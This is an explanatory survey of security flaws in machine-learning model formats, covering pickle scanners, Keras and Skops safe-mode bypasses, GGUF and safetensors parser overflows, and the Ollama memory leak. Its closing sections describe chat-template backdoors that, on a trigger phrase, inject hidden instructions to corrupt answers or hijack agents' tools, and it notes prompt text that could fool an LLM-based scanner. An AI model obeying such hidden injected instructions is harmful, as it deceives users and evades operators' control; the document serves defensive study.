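In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new technique than a real campaign. According to CNCF's *nullifAI*, both contained a reverse shell, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours.

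*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a file uploaded on 27 March 2026 under the name of a well-known Chinese language model. The file was ten kilobytes, far too small to hold such a model. It had 108 downloads when the report reached Hugging Face three days later. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Hala Ali, May 2026) describes another repository whose files, when loaded, searched the computer for sensitive data and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had already marked it as unsafe but still let people download it.

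A warning on Hugging Face doesn't always mean that a model is malicious. Qin and colleagues collected the scan results for 8,859 pickle files in popular recent repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found every one harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in images. These files used a general Python function that looks up part of an object by name, which is also useful to attackers. The "unsafe" label may be more accurate for less popular models, because a malicious upload seldom lasts long enough to become popular, but a count of flagged models is still a poor guide to the number of attacks.

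Attackers can also succeed without a pickle file. AI Shield Daily's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Delivers Infostealer Malware* (2026) reports that a repository imitating an OpenAI project briefly topped the site's trending list in May 2026 and recorded about 244,000 downloads. Its instructions directed people to run a script that installed a password-stealing program. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face started with a malicious dataset. The HDF Group's *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* explains that reading one of the dataset's files exposed data on Hugging Face's own machines, and that a separate flaw in template handling let the attacker run code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models.

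### Scanners that read a different file

Hugging Face runs several scanners on the pickles people upload and shows the results on its website. Most scanners use a disassembler to list a pickle's instructions without running them, then look for imports of functions that their developers consider dangerous. The Python documentation recommends Python's own disassembler for untrusted files because it doesn't execute the pickle.

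Scanning works only if the scanner reads the file the same way the loader does, and pickle has no official specification that defines how a file should be read. Python comes with three programs that read pickles: a loader written in Python, a faster loader written in C, and a disassembler. *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) tested whether all three interpret files the same way.

Their tool generates short random pickles that follow the format's rules and gives each one to all three programs. It replaces any imported function with a harmless stand-in, then checks whether one program reported an error where another did not. It also compares the final contents of the two loaders' stacks and memos. It found 14 discrepancies, each within ten minutes of starting a run. A researcher who spent 60 hours reading the code also found 14, ten of which the tool had found too.

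Four of the tool's discrepancies were critical to security. In each, the disassembler stopped with an error on a file that at least one loader accepted. A scanner built on the disassembler could therefore miss malicious instructions that would still run on the victim's computer. Applegate and Kellas confirmed this with a working example against a widely used scanner. Python's developers had fixed three of the four by the time of the paper.

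Cisco built a similar tool and found that unusual pickles could crash several scanners before they finished their analysis. Two of the three open-source projects it contacted fixed the errors. When Cisco uploaded test files to Hugging Face, some scans stayed "queued" indefinitely.

A LangSec researcher would want the scanner to reject any file it cannot read to the end. That would close most of these gaps but cause some false alarms on odd but harmless files. The loader could not apply the same rule without a redesign, because the pickle machine carries out each instruction as it reads it. A damaged pickle can therefore run an attacker's code before the loader reaches the damage. CNCF notes that after the February 2025 case, developers improved one scanner's handling of such files.

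### Judging what a pickle will do

Even a scanner that reads the file perfectly needs a way to tell which functions are dangerous, and lists work badly for this. Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners on 84 malicious models. One missed nine, mostly because the attackers used functions not on its list or loaded the harmful part indirectly. The other, which checked for only a few kinds of system activity, missed 40.

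Longer lists catch more attacks but also flag more harmless models. In tests by Qin and colleagues, the scanner PickleScan missed no attacks in the files it could read but flagged 28.7% of the harmless models. Another scanner, Fickling, flagged 99.5%. *Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026) compared four tools and concluded that none was dependable enough on its own to decide which models a company should accept.

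DITTO, which Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, checks both the name of a function and how the pickle uses the function. It lets the AI library's own loader find the pickle inside the model file, which avoids one source of disagreement. It then imitates the pickle machine, recording each risky call without making it, and discards the routine steps, which shortens the average record by almost 90%. Finally, it uses a language model to check whether what remains looks like normal reconstruction. The YOLO models pass this test because they use the suspicious function only to find their own parts.

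On 959 benign and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every attack and wrongly flagged about seven benign files, or 0.7%. If both tools' false-alarm rates held for the 9,544 pickle files in the team's survey, DITTO would raise about 70 false alarms and PickleScan about 2,700. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for PickleScan, but the extra time seems reasonable.

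DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses, though. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old model, DITTO missed 24 attacks. Most were obvious demonstrations that ran a command without doing harm, but a scanner should still catch those. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the pickle to make the language model classify the file as safe. One such attempt failed in a preliminary test, but that is little evidence of how DITTO would perform against a determined attacker.

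### PyTorch's restricted loader

A restricted loader avoids the disagreement between scanner and loader, because the same program checks each instruction and carries it out. PyTorch added such a loader in 2022 as an option called `weights_only`. The loader imports only functions on an allowlist, which covers those needed to rebuild ordinary weights. PyTorch at first left the option off by default so that old files would keep working, then turned it on by default in version 2.6.

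In the tests by Kellas and colleagues, the restricted loader blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused 95 of 252 benign ones. In a wider sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 15.4% contained a model the loader refused. Some library developers responded by switching the protection off in their own code. Flair, a text-analysis library, did this, so anyone who loads its models through the normal function loses the protection.

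The loader has also had serious flaws. PyTorch's documentation had described `weights_only` as safe, but OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) credits the researcher Ji'an Zhou with showing that a malicious file could still run code. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as vulnerable. People who had turned the option on for safety were exposed until they upgraded to 2.6.

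*Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, an August 2025 DEF CON talk, concerns TorchScript, a PyTorch format that saves a model together with its program. According to Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, PyTorch loaded these files through a separate code path that the allowlist did not cover. That path allowed more than 2,000 built-in operations, two of which could read or write files. Some projects required an old version of PyTorch, which left their users vulnerable long after the fix.

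A second flaw became public in January 2026. GCVE's *GHSA-63CW-57P8-FM3P* (2026) explains that the restricted loader didn't check that certain instructions were acting on the right type of object, or that the stated number of items in an array matched the data in the file. The second mistake repeats the "2aaa" problem. Either mistake could let a file corrupt memory, and potentially run arbitrary code, without importing a forbidden function. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists the flaw as fixed in PyTorch 2.10.0.

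### A separate allowlist for each library

PyTorch's allowlist has to suit everyone, so it leaves out functions that only one library needs. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that generates a separate allowlist for each library.

It starts with the source code of the library that will load the model. It uses the definition of the model's class to find which other classes the model can contain, then which classes those can contain, and so on. This produces a list of things a pickle may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For Flair, the lists had 1,186 and 62 entries. Producing the lists took less than 30 seconds for every library tested.

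Python lets programs add new parts to an object at any time, so the analysis sometimes misses something a harmless model imports. PickleBall therefore replaces a forbidden import with an empty dummy object and raises an error only if something tries to use the dummy. Many of the missed items are leftover training records that aren't needed to run the model.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 benign ones, or 79.8%, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's restricted loader. It loaded 17 of 18 Flair models, where PyTorch's loader loaded none, but only 15 of 51 models from the newest YOLO version tested. Some YOLO files referred to the same component by different names, which the allowlist did not cover. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them.

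There are two reasons to be cautious about the perfect detection rate. Qin and colleagues later re-examined the malicious collection and found that one of the 84 files was harmless. More importantly, the attackers who wrote the others expected a scanner at most, so they called functions that no sensible allowlist would include. An attacker who knew the list could try to combine permitted functions into something harmful, much as memory exploits chain fragments of existing code. Kellas and colleagues leave open whether this is possible under PickleBall's lists. As of October 2026, Qin and colleagues knew of no such attack using only the functions on PyTorch's much shorter list.

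## Keras and Skops: declarative formats that still ran code

The developers of Keras and Skops tried to avoid pickle's problems by describing models in JSON, which contains only text, numbers and ways to group them, not instructions. In 2025 Digregorio and colleagues found six ways for a Keras or Skops file to run code on the computer that loaded it. They demonstrated all six and reported them to the developers before publishing.

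### How a description becomes a model

A Keras model is a network of layers that each transform the numbers they receive and pass them on. A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive containing the model's weights and a JSON description of its layers. For each layer, the description gives the names of a Python module and something inside it, along with the settings to use. For example, an entry might specify the layer type Dense, from Keras's own layers module, with ten outputs.

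The security company JFrog examined the loader in JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025). For each entry, the loader does roughly this:

1. It imports the module and looks up the name.
2. It creates the object, using the settings from the file.
3. It calls the object on the output of earlier layers, to rebuild the connections between them.

This design is convenient because the loader can find a new type of layer by name, without any change to the file format. But it resembles pickle, whose loader also looks up names from the file and calls whatever they refer to. If a JSON loader accepts the name of any Python function, a JSON description can do nearly as much harm as a pickle.

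### Lambda layers and safe mode

Keras also has a type of layer meant to hold code. A researcher who wants to divide every pixel value by 255 can wrap a one-line Python function in a Lambda layer instead of defining a new layer type. When Keras saves the model, it stores the function's Python bytecode as text in the JSON. An attacker can put any Python code there.

Keras 2.13 introduced safe mode, which is on by default and blocks the loading of Lambda layers that contain bytecode. Like Office's macro block, it does not check what the code does.

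Before Digregorio and colleagues began their work, there were no CVEs for safe mode or the `.keras` format, but this was only weak evidence that either was secure. In January 2025 Keras's developers fixed a flaw that let one rarely used kind of weights file contain a pickle, but they published no advisory. Someone had reported the flaw to a bug bounty site almost a year earlier, and the site had apparently rejected the report.

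### Names that led outside Keras

Safe mode checked for bytecode but did not restrict names. If a name referred to an ordinary Python function, the loader accepted the function as a layer without further checks. Digregorio and colleagues made a file that named a standard function for running operating system commands, and the loader called that function while rebuilding the model.

JFrog found a similar attack through Lambda layers, which can refer to an existing function by name instead of storing bytecode. Keras always passes that function a tensor as its first argument, which would make most functions that run commands fail. JFrog's researchers instead used a standard Python function that picks the smallest items from a list. It accepts the tensor and lets the caller supply another function to apply to each item, which can be one that runs commands.

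Keras 3.9, released in March 2025, accepted names only from Keras itself and a few related packages. Eight days later, JFrog published a way around the rule. A model could use Keras's own download function, which saves a file to a chosen folder, to replace the list of keys that a computer accepts for remote login. OSV's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* (2025) lists version 3.10 as still vulnerable.

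Digregorio and colleagues made a file that combined other Keras functions. It called one to turn safe mode off, then used the normal loading function to load a model without protection. This showed that attackers could combine permitted functions under Keras's allowlist, a possibility Kellas and colleagues had left open for their own pickle allowlists.

Keras 3.11.0 stopped both attacks. The loader now accepts an object from a Keras module only if it is a type of component Keras can save, and the developers also blocked several risky functions by name. Corgea's *Keras is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* adds that the loader applies safe mode before it reads any settings from the file.

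This rule was much stricter, but some of Keras's own components can run code. One is a wrapper that lets a Keras model include a PyTorch component. In versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, a file containing this wrapper could run code even with safe mode on. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) records that the company reported the flaw on 30 July 2025 and that the developers published a fix two weeks later.

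### The older Keras format

Keras previously saved whole models as `.h5` files, which use HDF5, a general format for large arrays. These files can contain Lambda layers too. CERT/CC had pointed out that safe mode did not cover models saved in older formats, and the limit was also in Keras's documentation. But if a user loaded an `.h5` file with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting without a warning, so an attacker could run code with an ordinary Lambda layer.

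The person who reported this flaw asked several colleagues, all cybersecurity researchers, what they would expect to happen. According to OSV's advisory (2025), none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation.

Google's open-source security team, which coordinates reports about Keras, marked this one "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It told Digregorio and colleagues that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, a barrier that a vendor commits to defending. The team changed its view after learning that a file could turn safe mode off.

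Google's team added that the Keras developers might disagree. They did, and in version 3.11.3 they extended safe mode, including its restrictions on names, to `.h5` files. Google had declined to fix the flaw but still gave it a CVE number. As of late November 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* described no way around this fix.

### Skops: approving the wrong name

Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 for models made with scikit-learn, a Python library for traditional machine-learning methods. A `.skops` file is also a ZIP archive with a JSON description. Skops allows a list of common types by default. If a file uses other types, Skops does not load it until the user reviews their names and approves them.

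In two cases, the name Skops showed the user was different from the one it used. One kind of entry calls a function from Python's `operator` module, which contains basic operations such as addition but also a function that can call any other function. Skops showed the user the module and function names from the file, but then ignored the module name and looked up the function in `operator`. An attacker could therefore make a dangerous function look like part of a scikit-learn model.

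OSV's *Skops has Inconsistent Trusted Type Validation that Enables Hidden operator Methods Execution* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the user saw two plausible names. When the user approved them, Skops loaded a second model hidden in the archive, using a list of trusted types that the attacker had written.

The other kind of entry looks up an attribute of an object, such as one of its functions. Skops checked two fields that had no effect, but not the field that named the attribute. Attributes in Python often lead to other objects, so Digregorio and colleagues could start from a trusted scikit-learn object and reach Python's built-in functions, including one that runs text as code. The user had to approve only one type, Python's ordinary integer.

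In both flaws, the code that checked the file used different fields from the code that built the model. This resembles a parser differential, but within a single program. Skops 0.12.0 requires the checked fields to match those the loader uses, and it also shows the user attribute names.

The remaining flaw involved model cards, the pages that document a model. Skops loads a model to create its card. If the file was not a ZIP archive, Skops silently switched to joblib, a loader based on pickle, even if the file's name ended in `.skops`. Version 0.13.0 switches to joblib only if the user explicitly allows pickle.

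GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Skops package* listed no newer advisories in July 2026. That is mildly reassuring, but Keras's safe mode also had no reported vulnerabilities until researchers examined it closely.

### The scanner test

Digregorio and colleagues also tested whether Hugging Face's scanners would catch their files. With the company's permission, they uploaded the six demonstrations several weeks after the flaws became public. For comparison, they added five other Keras models, one of which contained a malicious Lambda layer. They did not disguise the malicious files. Hugging Face runs four scanners and shows the most severe result as its final label.

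| Uploaded file | Final label |
|---|---|
| Keras file that names an outside function | Unsafe |
| Keras file that turns off safe mode | None, because one scan never finished |
| Keras files with a malicious Lambda layer | Unsafe |
| Keras files with a harmless Lambda layer | Unsafe |
| Keras files without a Lambda layer | Safe |
| Two Skops files that exploit unchecked names | Safe |
| Pickle with a name ending in `.skops` | Unsafe |

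The two malicious Skops files got a "Safe" label because none of the scanners supported the format, although Hugging Face had introduced Skops as a secure alternative to pickle. One scanner reported "No issue" for files it could not analyse. A label like "not checked" would have been more accurate.

Only Protect AI's scanner caught the Keras file that named an outside function. JFrog's scanner missed it, although the company's researchers had described a closely related attack. PickleScan ignored a malicious pickle when its file name ended in `.skops` but detected the same bytes when the name ended in `.pkl`. Scanners had missed Melissa's `.rtf` files for a similar reason.

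The test shows that an attacker could get a "Safe" label using published flaws, without trying to hide them. It used only 11 files, too few to show how often the scanners make mistakes on ordinary uploads.

### What users thought "safe" meant

To find out how people interpret settings like safe mode, Digregorio and colleagues ran a survey, which 62 people completed. They analysed the answers of the 53 who had shared or loaded models before. Nine of those worked mainly in cybersecurity, and most of the others in machine learning or AI. Participants looked at short pieces of code that loaded a shared model and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each one.

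With safe mode off, the average rating was 4.5, and 44 people were worried about arbitrary code execution. With safe mode on, the average rose to 7.8 and only eight people were worried, half of them cybersecurity specialists. PyTorch's `weights_only` option had a smaller effect, raising the average from 5.9 to 7.0. The number worried about code execution fell from 28 to 13. Thirty-nine people said they would feel more comfortable if the model came from a hub such as Hugging Face.

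Some of this extra confidence was justified, since safe mode does block the easiest attack. The survey was also small, and the researchers recruited people through social media and direct contact, so they call the results indicative only. The two Keras examples differed only in the safe mode setting, which probably drew attention to it. Still, the large drop from 44 worried people to eight suggests that many users took "safe" to mean more than Google's security team was willing to promise.

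### Keras flaws disclosed in 2026

GitLab lists 11 Keras advisories for 2026, not counting a withdrawn duplicate, and at least three describe ways to run code. One involves a layer that runs an external model in TensorFlow's SavedModel format. OSV's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026) explains that Keras loaded these models even in safe mode, so an attacker's code could run when someone used the model. Keras now blocks this layer in safe mode, according to the release notes in *pypi Keras 3.13.2*.

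Another flaw was that Keras treated an unset safe mode as off. The main loading function turns safe mode on by default, but some functions for copying or rebuilding layers could leave it unset. Corgea found that Keras 3.14 then loaded Lambda bytecode. Version 3.15.0 treats safe mode as on unless someone has explicitly turned it off.

The PyTorch wrapper had a similar flaw, which could let it load a pickle without restrictions. The advisory for this flaw, OSV's *Keras* (2026), describes version 3.15.0 as vulnerable but also lists it as a fixed version.

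Several other flaws involve the weights, which safe mode does not cover. Keras stores them in HDF5, and an HDF5 file can refer to data in other files. GitLab describes how a malicious model could make Keras read a private file from the victim's disk and store its bytes as weights. An attacker could then recover the bytes from the model's output or from a copy the victim re-saved. The developers blocked this but overlooked virtual datasets, another HDF5 feature that can refer to outside files. According to another advisory, two Keras functions bypassed the checks on links. HDF5 also played a part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

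A weights file can also crash the program by declaring an enormous array. One file of a few hundred kilobytes declared an array with 50 million rows and 50 million columns. Keras tried to reserve memory for all 2.5 quadrillion numbers, although the file stored only a few bytes of the array's data.

Safe mode is still on by default, according to Keras' *Whole model saving & loading*. That page describes it as applying only to the newer `.keras` format, although the developers extended it to `.h5` files in 2025. They have since tightened `.h5` handling further, and *github keras-team/keras v3.12.2* lists a ban on external links and virtual datasets.

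These fixes help only people who install them. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release, but two versions from 2023 came next, with about two million downloads between them. Automated systems probably account for many downloads, so these figures don't show how many people were using old versions.

### What a name can refer to

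JSON has a simple, context-free syntax, and a perfect JSON parser would have accepted the malicious descriptions in these files. The danger came from what the loaders allowed the names in those descriptions to refer to. A recogniser for valid Keras models would therefore need, in addition to the JSON syntax, a definition of which components a file may name and which settings each may have.

Even an approved component can be dangerous, depending on its settings. One Keras layer converts words to numbers using a vocabulary, and its settings can give the location of a vocabulary file. GitLab reports that a malicious model could set that location to something outside the model, and so read local files or make requests to other computers, even in safe mode.

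XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, also saves models as JSON, but its files don't need to contain or name any Python code because all its models share a structure that is already in the library's code. Digregorio and colleagues consider this design more restrictive, though they did not search XGBoost for flaws.

Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that a truly safe mode was not really possible in Python. That is a reasonable view of a format that can save almost any Python component, but it is too broad for models in general. A loader could build a fixed set of layers from its own code and check every setting, without importing anything named in the file. Such a loader would have to refuse models with custom layers, which many researchers use to try out new designs.

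## GGUF and safetensors: formats meant to hold only data

Unlike pickle, safetensors and GGUF store a model's weights without instructions for rebuilding Python objects, so loading the weights does not involve calling functions named in the file. Qin and colleagues class both as data-based formats, which give stronger security guarantees because they restrict a file to predefined kinds of data. But a parser can still mishandle the numbers that describe the weights, and a GGUF file can contain a chat template, which is a small program.

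### Safetensors

Hugging Face introduced safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. The Safetensors specification divides a file into three parts:

1. Eight bytes give the length of the header.
2. The header, written in JSON, lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends.
3. The rest of the file is one block of data.

An article on Zenn, a site for programmers, shows the beginning of a real header. The first tensor has 49,152 rows and 576 columns of four-byte numbers, so it takes up 49,152 × 576 × 4 = 113,246,208 bytes. The header lists it as running from position 0 to 113,246,208. The second tensor has 576 numbers, or 2,304 bytes, and runs from 113,246,208 to 113,248,512.

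The header thus gives each tensor's size twice, once through its shape and once through its start and end positions. Apple's DNG decoder was vulnerable because it used two numbers without checking that they matched. A safetensors loader can check that the two sizes match before it reads the tensor data.

The format's other rules are just as easy to check:

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The header can be at most 100 MB | A file that exhausts memory with an enormous header |
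| The header must begin with "{" | Stray bytes before the JSON, which two readers might treat differently |
| Tensors cannot overlap | A small file that reuses the same bytes for many large tensors and fills the computer's memory |
| Tensors must cover the whole data block | A second file hidden in the gaps |

Because of the last two rules, the tensors' sizes must add up to exactly the length of the data block. The loader can therefore reject a one-kilobyte file that declares a trillion-byte tensor by comparing the declared size with the file's length. It can finish checking the description before it uses any of the data, which is close to what LangSec researchers recommend.

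The security company Trail of Bits audited safetensors, and kshirol-dev's *File Formats* says the audit confirmed that the format cannot execute arbitrary code. That slightly overstates the result, because an audit covers particular code at a particular time, and a program with its own loader can have its own bugs. Still, the claim is much easier to believe of safetensors than it would be of PDF, because safetensors has far less to check.

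In April 2026, safetensors moved from Hugging Face to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and repository, while the company's two main maintainers continue to lead the work. They are also working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch itself can use safetensors to save models. That could matter more for security than the change of owner, because PyTorch's use of pickle is a large part of why pickle models became common.

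Safetensors is simple partly because it leaves out other things a model needs, including a configuration, a tokenizer and usually a chat template, which are stored in separate files. Someone who downloads safetensors weights and then sets `trust_remote_code` to true can still run an attacker's Python code.

### GGUF

GGUF's designers wanted a single file that a small C program could load without other software. The formats GGUF replaced stored a model's settings as a list of untyped values. According to ggml's *gguf.md*, a program could not tell which architecture such a file was for, and adding a setting broke existing models. GGUF gives every setting a name and a type.

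A GGUF file has four parts:

1. The header contains the letters "GGUF", a version number, the number of tensors and the number of settings.
2. The metadata contains the settings. A value can be a number, true or false, a piece of text, or an array, and arrays can contain other arrays.
3. The tensor descriptions give each tensor's name, its dimensions (currently four at most), its number type and the position where its data starts.
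4. The data follows, with padding so that each tensor starts at a multiple of a fixed number, usually 32.

The opening letters let a loader reject other kinds of file immediately, and the types stop it from reading text as a number. Each piece of text is stored with its length instead of ending at a zero byte, which avoids the ambiguity that made the forged PayPal certificate possible. The padding speeds up loading by letting the operating system map the file straight into memory.

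Other parts of the specification allow programs to interpret the same file differently. Computers differ in the order in which they store the bytes of a number, and GGUF allows either order but has no field to record which one a file uses. A program that assumes the wrong order reads a 32-bit 1 as 16,777,216. If an optional setting is missing, one program may assume a default while another reports an error.

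Existing programs have also differed. oss-security's *Security Advisory* (May 2026) reported that llama.cpp's C++ reader rejected tensors with more than four dimensions but that the project's Python reader had no such limit. Developers use the Python reader in tools that convert and inspect models, so someone might open a suspicious file with it first. The advisory's severity ratings deserve some caution because one person found the flaws and published them on the same day.

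Unlike safetensors, GGUF does not record where a tensor ends, so a loader has to work out the tensor's size by multiplying its dimensions. This has caused more trouble than any other difference between the two formats.

### How an enormous tensor gets a small buffer

Multiplying a tensor's dimensions can cause an integer overflow, which works the same way in 64 bits as in one byte. In this example, each number in the tensor takes one byte:

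| | One byte | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|
| First dimension | 20 | 4,194,304 |
| Second dimension | 13 | 4,398,046,511,105 |
| True product | 260 | 18,446,744,073,713,745,920 |
| First value too large to store | 256 | 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 |
| Stored result | 4 | 4,194,304 |

The tensor on the right would need more than 18 billion gigabytes, but a carelessly written program would reserve about four megabytes for it. If another part of the program uses the original dimensions, it will read or write far past the end of that memory.

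A programmer can catch this overflow by dividing before multiplying. The largest number a byte can hold is 255, and 255 divided by 20 is less than 13, so 20 × 13 cannot fit. GGUF also gives the programmer a much lower limit to check against, because a tensor cannot be larger than the file that contains it. The Dolby and JBIG2 decoders had no such limit.

### Repeated overflows in llama.cpp

llama.cpp's parser has had this kind of error several times. In February 2024 Talos (2024), a security research group at Cisco, published an integer overflow involving the number of tensors in the header, which could let a file run an attacker's code.

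The next case, CVE-2025-53630, involved how llama.cpp added up the sizes of all the tensors to decide how much memory to reserve. The program also required each tensor to start exactly where the previous one ended, much like safetensors' rule against gaps.

A demonstration file in ggml's advisory passed that check. It declared one tensor of about 15.0 quintillion bytes and another of about 3.5 quintillion, each of which fits in 64 bits. The second tensor's stated position matched the running total, so llama.cpp accepted it and then added its size. The new total exceeded 2^64 by 1,024, so it wrapped round to 1,024. llama.cpp reserved only 1,024 bytes but set the second tensor's address about 15 quintillion bytes further on. The test program crashed when it tried to read from that address.

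A crash is much less serious than a takeover, although the advisory warns of out-of-bounds writes as well as reads. NVD's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) lists a severity of 8.9 out of 10. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-53630* reproduces an assessment by the US agency CISA, which recorded a proof of concept but no attacks.

The developers fixed the addition but missed another calculation in the same function. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) places the second flaw in a value called `mem_size` and describes it as a way around the earlier fix. The program again reserved too little memory, then read part of the file into it. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), this wrote at least 528 bytes past the end of the reserved memory. This would be more useful to an attacker than the first demonstration, because the attacker controls those bytes through the file.

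Six days after that record appeared, llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026) described CVE-2026-33298, a flaw in `ggml_nbytes`, the function that calculates the size of a single tensor. With certain dimensions, it returned about four megabytes for a tensor that needed billions of gigabytes. The total in the 2025 flaw was a sum of this function's results, so even a perfect check on the addition would not have helped if one of the sizes had already overflowed.

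The advisory gives build 7437 as the end of the affected range but build 7824 as the fix. Intruder treats every build before 7824 as vulnerable, which is the safer reading. One researcher has since posted a file, *GGUF ggml_nbytes Integer Overflow PoC*, with the unconfirmed claim that it still triggers an overflow when the tensor uses a compressed number type.

These repairs look like what LangSec researchers would expect from a shotgun parser. Each one fixed one calculation but left the next one using unchecked numbers from the file. Checking every tensor against the file's length before doing anything else would probably have prevented the 2025 flaw and CVE-2026-33298, provided the check itself could not overflow.

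### Bleeding Llama

Ollama is a popular program for running models on a personal computer or a company's own server. In 2026 the security company Cyera found that a GGUF file could make Ollama reveal the contents of its memory. Cyera named the flaw Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482).

Ollama lets users upload a model and convert its weights to another number type. People mostly do this to quantise the model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that Ollama multiplied a tensor's dimensions to work out how many numbers to convert, but never checked that the file contained that many.

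Cyera's demonstration file declared a tensor of a million numbers but contained only a fraction of them. Ollama would read two bytes for each declared number, or two million bytes in total, mostly from whatever lay next to the file's data in memory. The attack needed no integer overflow, because a million is an ordinary size for a tensor.

Ollama's developers wrote this code in Go, a memory-safe language, but used Go's `unsafe` package, which bypasses the language's checks. Cyera notes that this was the only place where Ollama used the package.

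An attacker who causes an out-of-bounds read still needs a way to see the result. In the 2015 font leak, a font drew the stolen data as black and white squares. Ollama instead wrote the data into the new model file as if it were weights. Quantising would have scrambled it, but an attacker could ask for a more precise number type, which preserved every bit. Ollama could also upload models to other servers and accepted a web address as a model's name, so the attacker could make Ollama send them the file.

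The stolen memory could include other users' conversations, the hidden instructions given to models, and passwords for other services. Programmers often connect coding assistants to Ollama, so the memory may also contain their source code.

Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, and The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) repeated the figure. Cyera did not explain how it counted them. Some of these servers may already have had the fix, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on the number of servers that strangers could attack directly.

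Cyera blamed the exposure on Ollama's default settings, which it said accept connections from any network and require no password. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) also says that no password is required, but says that Ollama by default accepts connections only from the same computer. Many people change that setting so colleagues can use the server.

Ollama's fix checks that each tensor lies within the file before reading it, and checks the length again before converting it. The developers had a fix ready on 25 February 2026, but the flaw had no CVE number until late April. Cyera asked MITRE for one in early March and eventually asked another organisation instead. In the meantime, Cyera warned the developers that users might delay installing an update if they weren't told it fixed a security flaw.

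Another researcher, Jeremy Brown, had used AI to help find what appears to be the same flaw. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), published on 22 April, describes it under a different number, CVE-2026-5757. CERT/CC had been unable to reach Ollama and reported that no patch existed. If the two flaws are the same, a fix had been available for almost two months.

There is no public evidence that anyone has attacked Ollama this way. As of 4 May, CISA knew of no exploitation of CVE-2026-7482, and OffSeq had found none of CVE-2026-5757 by 8 November. This is only mildly reassuring, because the attack consists of three requests that ordinary users also make, so an owner might not notice it.

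CERT/CC advised server owners to restrict who can upload models and to accept them only from trusted, verifiable sources. Checking the source helps someone choosing a model to download more than it helps the owner of an open server, where the attacker chooses and uploads the model. MITRE also suggested blocking outgoing connections, which would leave the stolen data in a file on the server.

Even if a GGUF parser had no flaws, attackers could have other ways into the inference engine. The Hacker News describes two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater: it did not verify an update's digital signature, and it let the update server influence where the file was saved. Someone who impersonated that server could install a program that ran every time the user logged in. The flaws became public after a 90-day disclosure period, before Ollama had fixed them.

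### Templates that run code

An attack through a chat template doesn't need a parser error, because engines are supposed to run these templates. For a single question, the template might write a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, and a marker that opens the model's reply. Each family of models uses different markers, and a model works badly with the wrong ones.

A fixed pattern would be enough for that, but models now also handle tools, images and optional reasoning, so template writers use Jinja2, a language with loops, conditions and functions for editing text. A GGUF parser can confirm that the template has the stated length, but the template's safety depends on the program that later runs it. Poll made the same point about strings that turn out to be database commands.

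In 2024 this led to a serious flaw, CVE-2024-34359, in llama-cpp-python, software for using llama.cpp from Python. The software ran templates without a sandbox, so a malicious model could execute arbitrary code (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*). An unrestricted Jinja2 template can look up the attributes of Python objects, and, as in the Skops attacks, those attributes can lead from a harmless object to a dangerous function. A sandbox for templates blocks those lookups.

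### Templates that change what a model does

Fogel and colleagues showed that a template can do harm without leaving its sandbox. They took ordinary GGUF models and added fewer than ten lines to each template. The new lines checked whether the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase. If it did, the template put a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt, ahead of any instructions from the person running the model. Otherwise it produced the same text as before.

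The researchers tested 18 models from seven families on four inference engines. When the trigger phrase appeared and the hidden instruction called for subtly wrong answers, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Other hidden instructions told the models to include a web address chosen by the attacker, and this succeeded more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, the models performed as well as the originals, so someone who tested a downloaded model in the usual way would probably notice nothing.

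The danger is greater when a model works as an agent, operating tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Fogel and colleagues also tested agents, in 3,868 runs. The hidden instructions took control of the agents' tools and got past every defence the two benchmarks offered. Those defences scan the material an agent receives, such as a web page or an email, for malicious instructions. They do not scan the template's instruction, because the template adds it while building the prompt.

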